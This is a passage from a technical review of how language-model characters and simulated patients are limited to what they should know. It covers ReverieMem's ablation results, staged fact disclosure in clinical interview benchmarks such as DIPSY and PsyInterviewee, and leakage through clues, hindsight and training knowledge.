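A harmonic mean is low when a system does well on one group of questions but badly on the other. An ordinary search of the whole book scored 63.8% on recall and 10.0% on refusal. It was right on 40% of all the questions, but its harmonic mean was only 18.9%. The best of the six methods Tang and colleagues used for comparison reached 38.7%.

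They then removed parts of ReverieMem to find out what each contributed. All the versions used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Recall (%) | Refusal (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Same facts, tags ignored | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, tags shuffled | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| No scene memory | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| No tagged facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |

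Ignoring the tags made both recall and refusal worse, so the tags evidently helped the model find the right facts as well as leave out the wrong ones. Removing the scene memory made refusal worse but recall better, so scene memory seems mainly to make the model refuse more often, perhaps because the summaries show where the character has been.

Correct tags alone did not make the model refuse reliably. Without scene memory, the search still returned only permitted facts, but the model answered more than half of the questions it should have declined. It may have guessed from the options, inferred an answer from the permitted facts, or remembered the novel from training.

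Shuffling the tags shows why permitted use matters. The shuffle made the tags meaningless, yet refusal stayed at 77.2%, only four points below the full system. A character missing facts at random declines many questions, including those it should answer, and recall fell by more than half.

The benchmark favours ReverieMem in one respect, because the tags that control its search also determine which questions the character should decline. A wrong tag could therefore produce a wrong answer that the benchmark counts as right. The score measures how well the system works when the tags agree with the answer key, not how accurately a model and its supervisors can tag a new book. Nobody outside the team has labelled the questions. ReverieMem also took longer to reply, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.0 seconds for a character description without any search, not counting the time spent building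 the memory.

### Patients who release facts under conditions

A simulated patient usually knows the hidden facts but doesn't volunteer them. The program therefore enforces a record of what the patient may say at the current turn, and adds to it as the clinician asks the right questions. Withholding the other facts from the writing model stops the patient from telling the whole story in answer to "What brings you in today?"

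A simple filter limits how many facts the model can use per turn. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in *MAQuE*, a benchmark of 3,000 simulated patients. It splits each patient's history into small units and lets the patient use at most three relevant ones per turn. When GPT-4o-mini played the doctor, the limit lowered the share of the history the doctor uncovered from 51.3% to 43.8%. Diagnostic accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.6% to 56.8%.

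Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, use a stricter filter to test how well models conduct psychiatric interviews. Each of their 345 patients has a hidden profile of symptoms and other details, such as how long the illness has lasted. For every item, a model has written a sentence in advance describing the experience in everyday words. The patient opens with one chosen symptom. After that, each reply takes two steps:

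1. **Alignment.** A model sees the profile items and picks the single one that the doctor's question is about, or "none".
2. **Generation.** A second call receives only that item, its prepared sentence, the conversation so far, and basic details such as the patient's age. It writes the reply. If the first step returned "none", the patient expresses uncertainty or says that the problem hasn't come up.

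The writing model can't reveal a symptom it hasn't been given, but it could invent one, because it learned in training which symptoms tend to occur together. Three clinical psychologists rated 46 conversations for fidelity to the profile, with lower scores for invented or contradictory details, and their average rating was 4.72 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 5 rated 2,068 conversations and gave an average of 4.81.

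These ratings suggest that the patients rarely made things up, but they don't measure leaks, because a reply that mentions a genuine symptom too early is still faithful to the profile. The design makes such leaks unlikely unless the alignment step picks the wrong item. One psychologist gave an average of only 3.93 because they counted it as an error when a patient denied a symptom missing from its profile. Shin and colleagues intended these denials, since each profile is supposed to contain all the patient's symptoms.

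*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient whose hidden facts each have an opening condition and a trust threshold. The program adds a fact to the prompt only when both are met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral, and falls when the clinician is dismissive. Suppose a patient has secretly stopped taking his tablets, and revealing this requires a question about medication and a trust level of 3. If the clinician asks at level 2, the program leaves the fact out. If a considerate remark then raises trust to 3 and the clinician asks again, the program adds it.

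The system also prevents a less obvious leak, through the conversation summary. The writing model receives only the last 12 exchanges and a summary of what the patient has already told the clinician, which another model keeps up to date. If the summarizing model saw a hidden fact, it could include it in the summary, so before each update the program removes any facts that are still hidden from the copy of the profile that model receives. The paper describes work in progress and reports no results.

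A system can unlock a fact without requiring the simulated patient to state it. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) simulates people confiding in an AI companion. Facts unlock in stages, but the speaker may still keep an unlocked fact private. Otherwise, the simulated person would just release information after a delay. If the companion is judgmental, the speaker goes back a stage and becomes guarded about the subject.

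A listener can infer from that guardedness that there is something to find out. Guardedness is realistic in a person who is reluctant to share a secret, but it would be a leak in Ilan, who has no secret to guard. A program that uses this design for a character who doesn't know a fact has to keep even the fact's existence out of the prompt.

*PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) plans what the patient will disclose and checks the reply, instead of filtering what the model sees. The patient's clinical facts are read-only, so an interviewer can't create a new one by assuming it. If the interviewer refers to medication the patient supposedly mentioned earlier, and the profile doesn't cover medication, whether the patient takes any remains open. A separate state, which changes during the interview, sets how much the patient is ready to disclose. The writing model receives all the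 facts and this state, and a checker can send the reply back for another attempt if it doesn't fit. A fact the patient isn't ready to disclose can therefore still influence the reply, as it can with any check on finished text.

The tests of this system mostly check for invented information. In 25-turn interviews with 30 simulated patients, removing the protected facts and the checks on them lowered a score for clinical accuracy from 3.57 to 1.55 out of 5. Language models assigned the scores, without review by clinicians, and they disagreed considerably. In the main comparison, one gave the full system 3.68 for clinical accuracy and the other 2.31.

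### Errors, clues and training knowledge

A filter depends on its access record, which can leave out things a character perceived or include things the character missed. Suppose Ilan had watched through the window as Mara moved the key. A program that grants access only to people in the room would leave the event out of his record, and Ilan would say "In the drawer" even though he saw her put it in the tin. A program that grants access to everyone in the room would let a sleeping guest report the whole conversation. Zhang's experiment doesn't measure such errors, and the shuffled tags in ReverieMem are far worse than any real record would be, so it is unclear how accurate the record must be.

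A correct record doesn't help if the program removes a fact but leaves clues to it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found this problem in tests where a model diagnoses a patient from a case description. Benchmark developers often delete the disease's name from the text. But much of the text was written after the diagnosis, and deleting the name left most of the extra diagnostic information in place. The result held for five models and for a simpler classifier. The study couldn't determine how much of that information came from hindsight and how much a doctor could have learned by questioning the patient.

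The audit recommends building each case from what doctors had recorded when the patient arrived. A speaker's prompt can be built the same way, from only what the speaker perceived. A program that instead deletes forbidden words from the full scene has to anticipate every clue. If the narrator's text mentions that Mara put the biscuits in a bowl to make room, deleting "tin" won't stop the model from working out where the key is. A prompt built only from Ilan's perceptions wouldn't contain the biscuits unless he had seen them.

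If Ilan had seen them, they would belong in his prompt, and the question would be what he should conclude from them. *Who Knows What* points out that filtering determines which evidence a character has, but not what that evidence supports. A model may be much better than Ilan at drawing the conclusion. Drawing it passes the strict test because nothing forbidden has reached the model, but a developer who wants a slow-witted character needs a record of the character's conclusions as well as his perceptions.

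Gao and colleagues record their Werewolf players' beliefs as probabilities that each player has each role. In 200 pairs of games, adding this record to the prompts was associated with a rise in the villagers' win rate from 20.5% to 39.0%. But the players' actions agreed directly with the record only about 21% of the time, and the villagers gained more when only the werewolves had it than when only the villagers did. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the players followed their recorded beliefs.

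Filtering also does not remove what the model learned in training. With no text from the novels, the model in Tang and colleagues' test still answered 36.4% of the recall questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from random choice among the five options. With the complete filter, it answered 18.8% of the questions it should have declined. Some of those answers may have come from what it had learned about *Dracula* or *Treasure Island* in training. An invented setting, as in Zhang's later scenes, avoids this problem, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who has to deal with real events.

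The problem is even greater when the knowledge the model is not supposed to have is a skill. Raphael, the simulated third-grader, subtracts by a faulty method, and the model has to see the numbers in a problem to make the error he would make. The program therefore can't remove the numbers, but they are also all the model needs to work out the right answer.
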